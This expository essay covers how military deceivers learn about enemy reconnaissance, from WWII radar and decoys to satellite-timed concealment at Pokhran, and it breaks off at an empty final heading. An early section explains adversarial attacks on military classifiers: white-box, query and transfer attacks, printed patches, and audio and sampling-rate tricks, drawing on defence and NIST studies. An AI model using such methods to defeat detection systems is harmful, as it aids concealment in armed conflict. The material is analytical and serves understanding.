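# What a deceiver must know about the target: studying enemy reconnaissance and gaining access to a military classifier

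## What are the things a deceiver has to find out?

Military deception means making an enemy believe something false so that he acts, or doesn't act, as the deceiver wants. Hiding real equipment and displaying dummy equipment are among its oldest forms. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020), the target of a deception is always a decision-maker, who, according to a footnote, may be a person or an artificial intelligence. Drones and satellites collect more pictures than people can look through, and armies have begun to use software for the first sorting. Someone hiding a vehicle now has to consider both human observers and software, and a method that fools one may not fool the other.

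Suppose an enemy drone photographs a truck parked at the edge of a wood. Traditionally, the picture goes to a photo interpreter, a specialist in picking military objects out of aerial photographs. The interpreter can conclude that a truck is there, even if little of it is visible, from a straight edge among the branches, a shadow too square for a bush, and a pair of wheel tracks that leave the road and stop at the trees. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010) lists shape, shadow and texture among the recognition factors, and names vehicle tracks, spoil and debris as the most common signs of military activity.

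In the newer arrangement, the same picture goes first to a classifier, a program that assigns a label, such as "truck", to an image or signal. (A detector also marks where in the image the object is.) The program calculates a number from the brightness of the pixels. It isn't programmed with any reason why tracks would stop at a wood. If the pictures used to build it happened to show trucks with tracks behind them, the tracks may raise the number; otherwise they may have no effect.

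### Four questions about the watcher

Someone hiding a truck has to find out when and from where the enemy looks, what the enemy's sensor registers, how the person or machine judging the picture reaches a verdict, and what that verdict was. NATO's list of intelligence requirements for deception planners covers most of this. It includes the enemy's surveillance equipment, the enemy's capacity to process what it collects, the preconceptions of enemy leaders, and any redeployment the deception has caused.

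A deceiver has to find out when the enemy looks and from what angles. Advanced sensors are expensive and often have narrow fields of view, so no army has enough of them to cover a whole battlefield all the time. The U.S. Army expects an enemy to send them where a cheaper, wider sensor or plain tactical reasoning already suggests a target, so it tells its soldiers to avoid detection by routine surveillance first. A classifier affects what happens to a satellite's pictures, but not the satellite's path. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the U.S. Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a near-future contest in which people can analyse only a small percentage of what the sensors collect and software handles the rest. With human interpreters alone, a badly hidden truck could survive because nobody got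 round to looking at the picture, but software makes that less likely.

Sensing depends most on the sensor band, the part of the spectrum that a sensor registers, such as visible light, infrared or a radar frequency. Light foliage may hide the truck completely from the eye but let imaging radar through. White paint that matches snow in visible light can look dark in ultraviolet, because snow reflects ultraviolet well and most white paints do not. Sensing also depends on how sharp the image is. When Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patterns to a Jeep to confuse a detector and filmed it from a drone, the patterns stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. The U.S. Army acknowledges that its troops rarely know which sensors they face. It advises them to guard against all known sensors where possible, though very few camouflage materials work across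 all bands.

The deceiver also has to find out how the target judges what it senses. A human judge relies on training and expectation, and NATO's planners work on the principle that it is easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to change it. They also warn against "mirror imaging", the assumption that the enemy will behave as one's own side would. That warning applies even more strongly to a classifier. The U.S. Army recommends that units photograph their own positions from the air to find out how they look to the enemy. This is a good test of looking and sensing, but it tests judging only for a human enemy, because the officer who studies the photograph is also human and his opinion of the camouflage is a poor guide to the score a program would give it.

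The target's verdict is usually the hardest thing to learn. NATO calls feedback, meaning any information about how the enemy took the deception, "paramount". But the deceiver mostly sees the enemy's behaviour, which is ambiguous. If no shell lands on the truck, the enemy may have missed it, judged it not worth a shell, or decided to watch who comes to drive it. NATO's planners also allow for cases where the enemy's intelligence staff believes the story but the commander is unwilling or unable to act on it.

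| Question | Photo interpreter, as in past deceptions | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Looking: when and from where? | Flight times and angles, and which pictures anyone had time to study | The same flights and angles, but software can go through far more of the pictures |
| Sensing: what does the sensor register? | Sensor band and sharpness of the picture | Sensor band and sharpness, and any rescaling before the picture reaches the program |
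| Judging: how does a picture become a verdict? | What the interpreter knew to look for and expected to find | Numbers fixed in training, and the score that the owner counts as a find |
| Verdict: what did the judge conclude? | What the enemy then reported, ordered or did | A label inside the enemy's computers; from outside, only what he does next |

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

To build a truck classifier, engineers collect many pictures and label each one "truck" or "no truck". A training program runs the pictures through the model, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. After many rounds, the engineers stop training, test the model, and use it on unlabeled pictures. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks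 from the U.S. standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage. In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay fixed during deployment until the owner adjusts them again by retraining the model on new examples.

In training, the model learns patterns that accompanied the label in the example pictures, not the concept of a truck as a thing that carries loads. It works well on pictures that resemble its examples but can fail badly on a picture that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* argues that this gives the attacker a built-in advantage, because the training data are finite while he can invent endless artificial variations. But most odd changes to a truck will not change its label, so endless variations help only an attacker who has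 a way to find one that works.

The model outputs a score, for instance 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The owner sets a threshold, and the system reports a truck when the score reaches it. Google points out in its teaching material on machine learning that the usual measures of a classifier's accuracy change when the threshold changes.

The classifier's threshold, the score at which it flags a picture, affects both how many trucks it finds and whether a disguise works. Suppose an army cuts a day's pictures into 1,000 squares, and ten of them contain a truck. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags twelve squares, seven with trucks and five with sheds or boulders. The three trucks it misses are false negatives. The five sheds and boulders are false positives, as a dummy truck reported as real would be. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 69 squares, nine with trucks and sixty without.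 The lower threshold finds two more trucks, but if the analysts can check only forty squares a day, they may prefer the higher one. Now suppose the deceiver throws a net over one truck and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. With the same classifier weights, the net hides the truck at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.5.

Hiding a target is meant to cause a false negative, while a decoy is meant to cause a false positive. In the contest that Zhang and colleagues describe, people review the positive detections before anyone acts on them. A truck that the classifier misses is not reviewed, at least within that system, so fooling the classifier may be enough. A dummy that the classifier flags goes to a human analyst, who may notice that it casts the wrong shadow. That can be worse than having no dummy, because the U.S. Army warns that an enemy who recognises a decoy will search harder for the real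 target, since decoys usually stand near what they protect. Crude dummies can still be useful if the purpose is to give analysts so many false alarms that they stop trusting the system. Zhang and colleagues mention this use but tested only hiding.

### Ways of learning how a model judges

An adversarial attack is a change to an input, computed against a model to make it give a wrong answer. Draping a net over a truck, by contrast, takes some experience but no mathematics. In the laboratory, researchers often change the image file directly. Zhang and colleagues exclude this from their scenario because an enemy who can alter files inside a military network could also do more destructive things there. The remaining option is to change the scene itself, and the best-known way to do this is with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern placed on or near the object.

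An attacker needs knowledge to compute the change to the input, and he can get it in very different ways. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the model, including its weights, and uses its gradients (how fast the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly) to work out which change will do the most damage. In a query attack, he cannot see inside the model, but he gives it inputs and observes its answers. Vassilev and colleagues separate the cases in which he receives a score from the harder ones in which he receives only a label. In a transfer attack, he computes the change on a substitute model, which he has built or borrowed for the purpose, and uses it against another model that he has not seen.

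All of these attacks depend on how the enemy's model classifies what it is shown. The white-box attacker already knows this. The query attacker works it out from many of the model's verdicts, so he cannot start without access to them, and a deceiver whose only feedback is whether a shell arrives gets very few. The transfer attacker guesses that the enemy's model makes the same mistakes as his own. None of them learns from this when the drone will next pass over the wood.

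Much of the literature uses the term "black-box" attack, which causes some confusion because its meaning varies. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has no access to the target and must build a substitute. Vassilev and colleagues apply it mainly to an attacker who can query the target but knows little or nothing else about it. The difference matters for a military classifier, because training a substitute is much easier than getting an enemy's system to answer queries. Real attackers may also have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights, and Vassilev and colleagues call these intermediate cases "gray-box" attacks.

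### Fooling the sensor and fooling only the classifier

An altered recording can fool a classifier without fooling a listener. Zhang and colleagues recorded the sentence "we plan on retreating" and used an existing white-box method to add faint static computed against a speech-recognition program. The program transcribed the result as "continue forward", although the altered clip sounded the same as the original to a listener. The deception lasts only until somebody plays the recording, and this method does not work reliably when the sound has to travel over the air.

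A deceiver can sometimes fool only the program without computing an attack or knowing the program's weights. The same researchers tested a system that identifies speakers by their voices, which was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings. Lowering the sampling rate, the number of times per second that a recording captures the sound, reduced its accuracy to 32 percent. Cutting the rate by even one tenth, a change too small for the human ear to notice, lowered accuracy markedly.

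A patch on the truck belongs in the same category. An analyst who opens the picture will see a truck with a conspicuous printed patch on it. The patch also has no effect on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes gathered along a flight path and does not detect printed colour.

To fool the sensor, a deceiver needs to know little about how the enemy interprets the resulting picture. If a truck stands behind an earth bank or a masonry wall, the radar receives no echo from it, so neither an experienced interpreter nor a newly retrained classifier can find it in the picture. How the enemy interprets the picture also matters little when a dummy returns the right heat and radar echo, although the deceiver must still put it where a truck might plausibly be.

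Disturbing the sensor is not enough, though. A corner reflector, a cheap three-sided piece of metal that reflects radar waves back to their source, makes a bright spot in a SAR image that can obscure a vehicle next to it. But analysts know that bright spots are probably man-made, and simple software finds them without machine learning. The enemy may not be able to tell what is under the spot, but he now has a reason to send a camera.

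Radio transmitters can in principle do better. By sending a radar false echoes, they can put noise or invented objects anywhere in its image and deceive both software and people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy who can do this has no reason to limit himself to noise that fools only the software, but they did not assess how well such transmitters would work in practice. The deceiver has to track the radar very accurately while it passes. He doesn't need the classifier's weights, but he has to know a great deal about where the sensor is and what it registers.

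## How did past deceivers learn when the enemy looked and what his sensors registered?

Deceivers have usually learned about an enemy's reconnaissance schedule and sensors through calculation, leaks, captured equipment, or intercepted transmissions. Some of this knowledge took almost no effort to get. Reconnaissance satellites are the clearest example, because nobody can hide a satellite's path for long.

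### Calculating a satellite's passes

An American reconnaissance satellite of the 1990s circled the Earth about once every 99 minutes. Because the Earth turned in that time, each orbit crossed ground about 25 degrees west of the last. Anyone who knew the size, shape and tilt of the orbit, and the satellite's position at one moment, could compute when it would later pass over any place. These predictions held until the satellite fired its engine to change orbit.

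The United States stopped publishing these figures for its spy satellites in 1983. Hobbyists then found the satellites with star charts, stopwatches and binoculars. *Hobbyists Track Down Spies in Sky* (Loeb, 1999) describes how they posted the orbits on the internet, where anyone with a personal computer could use them.

Governments had been calculating satellite passes for much longer. *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) describes hiding sensitive work during passes as standard procedure for both superpowers. It cites a book on the Glomar Explorer, the ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In the book's account, a crewman began lowering a steel cable only when the Soviet satellites had moved out of photographic range.

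### What the United States showed India in 1995

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, in the desert of Rajasthan. In late 1995, American analysts saw signs in satellite pictures that it was preparing another test there. Declassified messages that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive describe cables that seemed to change shape between pictures, a mound of earth for plugging a shaft, and many trucks and people. The analysts were unsure what this meant, and one message called it "clear as mud".

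In mid-December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. India did not test, but its government had now seen the site as the Americans saw it. Such a photograph shows how small an object the camera can resolve and the direction from which the picture was taken. A diplomat who presents it as proof also reveals which marks his analysts treat as evidence.

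Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that the meeting gave India an excellent understanding of what the analysts looked for. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the U.S. Congress, says only that the protest may have given India some insight. The episode set India back by a postponed test at most, since the prime minister at the time had probably not decided to go ahead.

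### Hiding the work of 1998

India's new government under Atal Behari Vajpayee ordered nuclear tests in April 1998. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), the army engineers at Pokhran did much of the work at night. They returned heavy machines to the same parking spot by dawn, so that an analyst comparing two daytime pictures would conclude that nothing had moved. They also shaped sand heaps like the wind-blown dunes nearby and replanted native vegetation over buried cables.

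These measures match the trucks, earth and cables of 1995 almost one for one, which fits Clark's view, though any competent engineer might have thought of them. The engineers also had less to hide than they would have had at a new site. Swarajya's *A Phenomenal Pokhran Mission From Site Selection To Shaft Sinking* reports a 2008 interview in which the official in charge of preparing the site said that India had dug the two deep shafts in 1981 and 1982. Netting covered the shaft mouths, but according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive this may have been a mistake, because putting netting over a hole that had lain open for years is itself a change.

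The pass times mattered at night too. Ordinary cameras don't work in the dark, but the Americans' Keyhole satellites could also take infrared images, and their Lacrosse satellites used radar.

One week after the first tests, Allen Thomson, a retired CIA scientist, worked out the gaps in satellite coverage in *India evaded sypsats?* (Thomson, 1998). He used the hobbyists' orbits for three Keyhole-type satellites and two Lacrosses, ignored passes too low on the horizon to be useful, and assumed that the Indians needed at least three clear hours for any large job. He found gaps of three to nearly eight hours, generally two a day. The three simultaneous explosions of 11 May came in the middle of a gap of more than four hours, about 2.5 hours before the next satellite passed over.

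That last finding is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because the two long gaps on 11 May added up to about ten hours, and a moment picked at random would have fallen in one of them about two times in five. The engineers had also planned to fire at about nine in the morning but did so nearly seven hours late. The gaps could hide the preparations, but the explosion itself did not need hiding, since seismometers around the world recorded it and Vajpayee announced it the same day.

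### Documented facts and later legend

The New York Times later reported that work at the site stopped whenever an American satellite flew overhead. The evidence for this is thin, and none of the accounts below is a record of what the crew did. Five days after the first tests, the Associated Press' *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998) reported that American officials "now believe" the Indians had been able to halt suspicious activity during passes. It also quoted a physicist at an independent institute in New Delhi, who said that hiding the work was merely a matter of choosing the hours. Loeb cites an Indian expert who said that India had made its own calculations.

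According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's timetable for the last night, the engineers sealed the first shaft at 8:30 p.m. on 10 May, then lowered the largest device into the second and sealed that shaft at 4 a.m. Thomson's pass times show six satellite passes over the site in those seven and a half hours, each lasting 11 to 17 minutes. The crew may have stopped for each pass or kept working under the sheds that stood over the shafts. They filled and sealed the third shaft between 4 and 7:30 a.m., when no satellite was overhead. That is consistent with deliberate timing but doesn't prove it.

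According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India held its tests on 11 May because that was the earliest practical date. The scientists needed 30 days' notice. India's president, who did not know about the tests, was abroad until 10 May, and the daughter of one of the two leading scientists was getting married on 27 April, so his absence would have been noticeable. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, instead told members of Congress that India had deliberately chosen the season of sandstorms, which blind cameras and wipe out tyre tracks. The storms may have helped, but sand would not have stopped the radar satellites.

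Clark also writes that India prepared to test a short-range anti-aircraft missile at Chandipur, a range on India's east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. India brought in extra equipment to make this look like a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that the Americans watched closely. American satellites reportedly concentrated on Chandipur and took few or no pictures of Pokhran. The idea is plausible, because a satellite's operators have to choose where to point it, and an enemy who knows their priorities can influence that choice. But the account rests on press reports from the same month, and the head of the official American inquiry publicly gave it little credence. It is also hard to reconcile with the pictures a satellite took of Pokhran on the last morning.

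### The pictures nobody read in time

On the day of the explosions, an American official wrongly told Gertz, in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, that the satellites had detected nothing. An extract from *Time* magazine in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998) says that photographs taken six hours before the blasts showed clear evidence of the preparations. The agency that interpreted satellite photographs received them, but it was processing pictures from India on a routine schedule.

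Thomson's table supports the timing. It puts a Keyhole-type satellite above Pokhran from about 9:40 to 9:55 that morning, Indian time, two hours after the engineers had sealed the last shaft and six hours before the explosion. It was then just after midnight in Washington. Five more passes followed before the explosion. The Associated Press found that none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert, because earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, the single analyst assigned to the site did notice something suspicious and was waiting for a second opinion when India announced the tests.

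In both versions, the failure in the last six hours came from unread or half-read pictures. The EurAsian Times' *How American CIA Failed To Detect India’s Vajpayee-Era Nuclear Test Preparations* reports that Vajpayee's former private secretary also blamed American analysis more than technology. It is harder to divide responsibility for the preceding weeks between American error and Indian concealment. Best writes that the Americans watched the site regularly but not constantly, and that the inquiry found they had collected far more imagery than anyone could examine. The concealment worked partly because it only had to survive a quick look. Good hiding in April also helps explain why no one was on alert in May. The head of the inquiry said that American failure and Indian success contributed about equally, and the evidence gives little reason to differ much from his estimate.

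India's knowledge of the satellites stayed accurate for the two and a half years between the ambassador's visit and the tests. The satellites' orbits had not changed much, and Thomson noted that the long gaps had existed since at least September 1996.

### A satellite whose purpose the Soviets missed

Knowing when a satellite will pass overhead is of little use to someone who doesn't know that it carries a camera. In December 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, a Keyhole satellite that sent digital pictures to the ground within seconds or minutes instead of dropping capsules of film. Soviet radars tracked it, but according to a Defense Intelligence Agency account, the Soviets classified it as a satellite that took no photographs.

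In *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week’s Decision to Sit on One*, Covault (2016) recalls that he had pieced together what the KH-11 satellite was as a journalist, and that General David Jones asked him early in 1977 not to print it. Jones told him that intercepted conversations showed the Soviets thought it was probably a weather satellite. They left missile silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered during its passes, which they did not do for satellites they knew to be photographic.

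William Kampiles, a young watch officer at the CIA, ended this advantage. He resigned in November 1977, took a copy of the KH-11's manual with him, and sold it to a Soviet agent in Athens. The manual explained how the system worked, what it could do and what its limits were. *CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial* (Zimmer, 1978) reports that, according to the prosecution, Kampiles received $3,000 of a promised $10,000. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

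During 1978 American analysts noticed that the KH-11 satellite was photographing fewer troop deployments, SS-20 mobile missiles and Backfire bombers. Wilson's sources said that the Soviets were moving some weapons out of the camera's range when the satellite passed overhead. Missile silos and submarines under construction could not be moved.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American officials, some of whom had a stake in the story. Jones wanted to stop an article, and the officials who spoke to Wilson were talking a week after Kampiles's conviction, as a fight over an arms control treaty approached. U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) pointed out that nobody outside the two intelligence services could judge whether the Soviets had really misread the satellite.

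The change in Soviet behaviour is fairly well supported, for two reasons. Jones made his claim about a year before the sale, so nobody invented it to explain the leak, although Covault published the conversation only decades later. And in the Defense Intelligence Agency's account, analysts saw the new hiding first and inferred from it that someone had talked, which helped to start the investigation. The manual probably caused all of the change, but Wilson's officials said they couldn't be sure.

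*Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* (Lardner, 1985) reports that a prosecutor at another spy trial in 1985 acknowledged that the 1976 manual still described the KH-11 as it was then operating. A senior CIA official argued there that the Soviets could not have relied on the manual without confirming evidence, such as the photographs that the defendant had leaked to a magazine. He was testifying for the prosecution, but his argument was reasonable, because a stolen document may be a plant or may describe capabilities that the engineers never achieved, although the KH-11 did turn out as planned.

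### Listening to a radar, and then stealing it

A camera only receives light, but a radar has to transmit, so anyone with a suitable receiver can measure its frequency. In the Second World War, the British used this against the Würzburg, a German radar with a dish aerial that directed anti-aircraft guns and helped guide night fighters.

The British got their first hint of the Würzburg radar in November 1939, when an anonymous German scientist sent them notes, now known as the Oslo Report, that mentioned a radar under development on a wavelength of about 50 cm. In 1941 British aircraft carrying search receivers picked up signals at about 53 cm. A low-flying reconnaissance pilot then photographed a Würzburg on the cliffs at Bruneval, near Le Havre. On the night of 27 February 1942, about 120 British parachutists landed there with a radar mechanic, dismantled the set's main components, captured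 one of its operators and left by sea. Two raiders died and the Germans captured six.

The best-known use of this knowledge was Window, strips of metal foil on paper that bombers dropped to fill the radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects most strongly when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, because the incoming wave then drives a large current back and forth along it, and the current radiates a wave of its own. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency, so at 560 MHz (560 million cycles per second) it is 300 million metres per second divided by 560 million, or about 54 cm. Half of that is about 27 cm, the length the British used.

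A tumbling half-wave strip has an average radar echo of about 0.15 times the square of the wavelength, according to a rule of thumb in radar engineering. For the Würzburg, that is about 0.04 square metres. Two thousand strips, once spread out, have a combined echo of nearly 90 square metres, enough to pass for a large bomber.

The British did not need the raid for this calculation, because the receivers had already measured the wavelength of 53 cm. That gives a strip of 26.5 cm, and half a centimetre makes no practical difference. The raiders brought home knowledge that a receiver could not supply. The parts showed how the set worked and how far its operators could retune it to escape jamming. Serial numbers helped the British to estimate production, and the prisoner gave them an idea of how well Germany trained its operators. The raid also led the Germans to put barbed wire around their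 other radar stations, which made the stations easier to find in aerial photographs, and the British moved their own radar laboratory inland for fear of a raid in return.

The British then held Window back for more than a year because the Germans could copy it as soon as the first strips reached the ground. Germany had tested its own strips and held them back for the same reason. British bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and 12 of 791 aircraft failed to return, a much lower share than usual for that target. The Würzburgs were still working close to the frequency the British had measured two years before.

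### The radar set from Rotterdam

Germany made a similar find in February 1943. British bombers had just begun to carry H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground below. Within days of its first use, a Stirling bomber equipped with H2S came down near Rotterdam, and the Germans recovered the damaged set. It worked on a wavelength of roughly 10 cm, at a power that German engineers had not thought practical. The British had argued at length over whether to risk flying it over enemy territory, because its key component, the magnetron, was a block of copper that was hard to destroy.

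Germany had to do little more than rebuild the radar set it had found. The rebuilt set showed what a navigator would see. Towns appeared bright because walls send the radar's pulses back, and water appeared dark because its smooth surface reflects them away from the aircraft. Lakes and rivers made good landmarks, so German crews floated corner reflectors on some lakes to keep the water from appearing dark. There is little documentation of how many navigators the reflectors misled.

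Germany also built a receiver called Naxos, which allowed night fighters to home in on the 10 cm transmissions. Late in 1943 the British introduced a 3 cm version of H2S, which a receiver made for 10 cm could not pick up. The corner reflectors still worked against it, because they depended only on H2S making its map from echoes, and a corner reflector returns a strong echo at any wavelength much smaller than itself. Its peak echo grows in proportion to one over the square of the wavelength, so the same reflector's echo was about eleven times stronger at 3 cm than at 10 cm.

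### Green paint on infrared film

A leaf and a coat of paint can be the same green to the eye but look quite different on infrared film. Chlorophyll absorbs most visible light, green least, but the inner tissue of a living leaf scatters back about half of the near infrared, the light just beyond visible red. Many ordinary green paints absorb near infrared, so on black-and-white infrared film a wood looks pale and a gun painted with one of them looks dark. During the Second World War, Kodak made a colour version for the American forces, called camouflage-detection film, which showed living foliage as red and many green paints as blue or purple. Cut branches also became detectable as they withered.

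A deceiver could discover this weakness without a spy by loading his own camera with infrared film, photographing his own guns and comparing paints until one matched the leaves. Chemists had green pigments, such as chromium oxide, that also reflect near infrared. The deceiver still had to know, or guess, that the enemy used such film, but if he was wrong, he lost only the money he spent on better paint. The finding still holds because leaves reflect near infrared now as they did then.

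### Why the knowledge lasted

In all these cases the deceiver learned about something that the enemy could not change quickly. Moving a satellite into a very different orbit takes more fuel than it can usually spare, and a replacement took years and a great deal of money. According to The Space Review, a descendant of the KH-11 launched in 2005 was still working twenty years later. When Loeb wrote in 1999, the American satellite agency wanted to close the gaps, and one proposal called for up to 48 small radar satellites that would watch chosen targets almost continuously. They would have made a timetable like Thomson's useless, but Congress cancelled the programme in 2000.

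Radars changed faster, but a new wavelength still required new sets and aerials. German engineers altered the Würzburgs to use more frequencies and to distinguish moving aircraft from drifting foil, with partial success. A new night-fighter radar, the SN-2, was more effective against the foil. It worked at around 90 MHz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres, so jamming it required strips more than a metre and a half long, and the 27 cm strips hardly affected it. The British first got a set to examine in July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake with an SN-2 on board, and they then introduced longer strips.

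The owner of a classifier can make a comparable change by retraining it, without replacing the camera, drone or satellite. What a deceiver learns from a captured drone's computer may therefore go out of date much sooner than what the British learned from the Bruneval raid.

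## How did they learn how interpreters judged, and whether a trick had worked?

An enemy's photo interpreters were in one respect easier to study than his radars. Both sides in the Second World War trained interpreters to look for much the same clues in the same kind of photograph, so a deceiver could learn most of what he needed from interpreters on his own side. Finding out what the enemy had concluded was much harder. The Allies did it mainly by reading German messages and controlling German spies, and at least once they found out years too late to use the information.

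### The interpreter's clues

Some clues come from the way surfaces reflect light. *FM 5-20 Camouflage* (1940), a U.S. Army manual, explains that a smooth surface looks pale in a photograph, while standing vegetation looks dark because it is full of small shadows. A truck that crosses a meadow flattens the grass and leaves a pale line. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *FM 5-20B Camouflage Vehicles* (1944) warns that such tracks may reveal a unit's strength as well as its location.

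Shadows also show an object's height. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the height of an object on flat ground is 0.58 times the length of its shadow (the tangent of 30 degrees). A five-metre shadow therefore means an object nearly three metres tall, about the height of a tank. A sheet painted to look like a tank and laid flat on the ground casts no shadow.

Interpreters could see height more directly with a stereoscope. The aircraft took overlapping photographs a few seconds apart, and the stereoscope showed one to each eye, so buildings seemed to stand up from the ground. NCAP, Scotland's national collection of aerial photographs, has a wartime picture in which netting makes square bunkers look like a vague oblong. NCAP notes that such netting is often nearly useless against stereo photography, because the structures underneath stand out in three dimensions.

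The 1940 manual also tells units to avoid arranging a group in a regular pattern. Four guns under four good nets still look like a battery if the nets stand in an evenly spaced row. An interpreter with last week's photograph needed to look only for changes, so the engineers at Pokhran returned their machines to the same spot by dawn.

### Inspecting one's own work

A camouflage manual shows what its writers expect an interpreter to notice, so a captured copy was worth reading. The British also questioned captured German airmen in 1940 and 1941, and learned about their tactics and choice of targets.

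The steadiest source was their own side's photo interpreters. At RAF Medmenham, west of London, the Allies' central photo interpretation unit had a group called Q-Section, which NCAP describes as responsible for finding enemy decoys. Interpreters who looked for mistakes in German decoys every day could recognise the same mistakes in British ones. An air force could also photograph its own decoys and show the pictures to interpreters who had not been told what was there. The 1968 edition of *FM 5-20 Camouflage* calls photography indispensable for inspecting camouflage as well as for detecting it.

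This method depends on the enemy's interpreters being similar to one's own. German interpreters probably were similar to Allied ones, since both worked with similar cameras and looked for similar equipment, but historians have studied the Germans much less.

### Turner's decoys

In September 1939 the British government put Colonel John Turner, a retired army engineer, in charge of building decoys. He had been the Air Ministry's director of works and, according to Fairhead's *Decoy Sites*, was also a qualified pilot. He knew how the RAF laid out an airfield and how one looked from a cockpit.

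Turner's first decoys were K sites, which were dummy airfields for daytime, and Q sites, which were lights on poles that imitated an airfield at night. German aircraft had photographed many permanent RAF stations before the war, so by day nobody could pass off an empty field as one of them. A K site instead imitated a satellite airfield, a spare landing ground without large buildings.

Turner learned whether his decoys worked from where the Germans attacked. By 19 September 1940 they had made 13 daylight attacks on K sites and 27 on the real stations that the K sites protected. At night they had attacked Q sites 95 times and the corresponding real stations 34 times. The decoys drew about a third of the attacks by day and nearly three quarters by night. The British noticed that the Germans rarely bombed real satellite airfields either, and concluded that the buildings on the permanent stations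 were the main attraction. A K site could therefore draw few bombs even if it had fooled every German interpreter.

At night, bomber crews could see little except lights, and Turner had to guess how the crews would interpret them. *In the Dark*, a thesis chapter on wartime camouflage, describes how the shift to night bombing forced British camouflage workers to rethink what they knew about the bomber's view. British pilots sometimes mistook Q sites for real airfields and tried to land on them, which was an unplanned but fairly convincing test of the deception.

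The Q sites followed a fairly standard pattern, and the British worried that the Germans would learn to recognise it, so they began to vary the lighting. Wisniewski et al. (2025) surveyed the remains of decoy sites with drones and laser scanners and found that their construction also varied. In a family recollection on The Wartime Memories Project's *Home Defence RAF Decoy & Concealment Group during the Second World War*, a woman who served in Turner's organisation said it had to abandon any site the enemy identified. German observers who recognised one decoy would start to doubt the others.

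Late in 1940 Turner added Starfish sites, large controlled fires in open country that imitated a burning town. Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light* explains that the operators meant to light them after a first wave of bombers had hit the real target, so that later waves would aim at the decoy. The decoy crews estimated how many pounds of bombs had landed on their sites and signalled the figures to another section of Turner's organisation.

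We Are The Mighty's *That time the British burned down fake cities* gives an official estimate of 730 diverted raids, and by another estimate about 968 tons of bombs fell on the decoys. These totals are uncertain because the decoy crews could count craters but couldn't know whether a bomber had mistaken the fire for a town or had got lost. Archaeologists who excavated the original Starfish site, in the Mendip Hills, in 1992 found no trace of bomb craters, so some sites may have drawn no bombs.

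### The concealment before El Alamein

In autumn 1942 the British Eighth Army in Egypt was preparing to attack the German and Italian line at El Alamein, with the main attack planned for 23 October in the north. According to History of War's *Operation Bertram*, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Richardson of the army's planning staff had to hide the northern build-up, suggest an attack in the south, and make the enemy expect it about two weeks after the real date. Major Geoffrey Barkas, who commanded the camouflage department in the Middle East, learned of the plan on 17 September and had five weeks to carry it out.

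Tanks were the main problem, because a mass of them in the north would have given away the plan. Barkas's department used "sunshields", covers that made a tank look like a truck from the air. Weapons and Warfare puts the number issued at 772 and describes how the army moved an armoured corps forward with them. The crews visited their hiding places in advance. From the night of 20 October, they drove up in the dark and fitted the sunshields before first light. Behind them, other soldiers erased the tracks, collected the empty fuel cans, and replaced each real tank with a dummy. A German interpreter who compared photographs from before and after would have seen what looked like the same tanks in the rear, and a few more trucks in an area already full of them.

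The British hid petrol tins in old masonry-lined trenches near El Alamein, which the Germans must have photographed many times. They stacked the tins against the walls, where they hardly changed the shadows. According to the camouflage officers, British interpreters studied test photographs and could not tell the filled trenches from the empty ones. This was the best kind of self-inspection, because the interpreters did the same job as the enemy's and looked at the same kind of picture.

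In the south, the army began building a dummy water pipeline on 26 September, at a pace that suggested it would be finished in early November. It also set up dummy guns and then neglected them, so that the Germans would notice they were fake and stop watching. Just before the battle, it replaced them with real guns.

The British knew roughly what the Germans could do from the air. They read much of the German air force's radio traffic, and they had far more aircraft. The Germans had about 20 reconnaissance planes on Crete that could support the battle. The British could only guess which places these planes would photograph and whether anyone would compare the pictures. They exchanged the tanks for dummies overnight in case a careful interpreter had photographs of both areas on consecutive days, though there may have been no such interpreter. The neglected dummy guns depended on a different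 guess, that an interpreter would notice they were dummies.

The German commanders had split their armour between north and south, and they kept the southern half in place for about three days after the attack began, as the British had wanted. This is only moderate evidence that they expected an attack in the south, because commanders with no idea where the attack would come might also have divided their tanks. Wilhelm von Thoma, a German general captured in the battle, reportedly said that he had expected a southern attack, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

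### Reading the enemy's reaction

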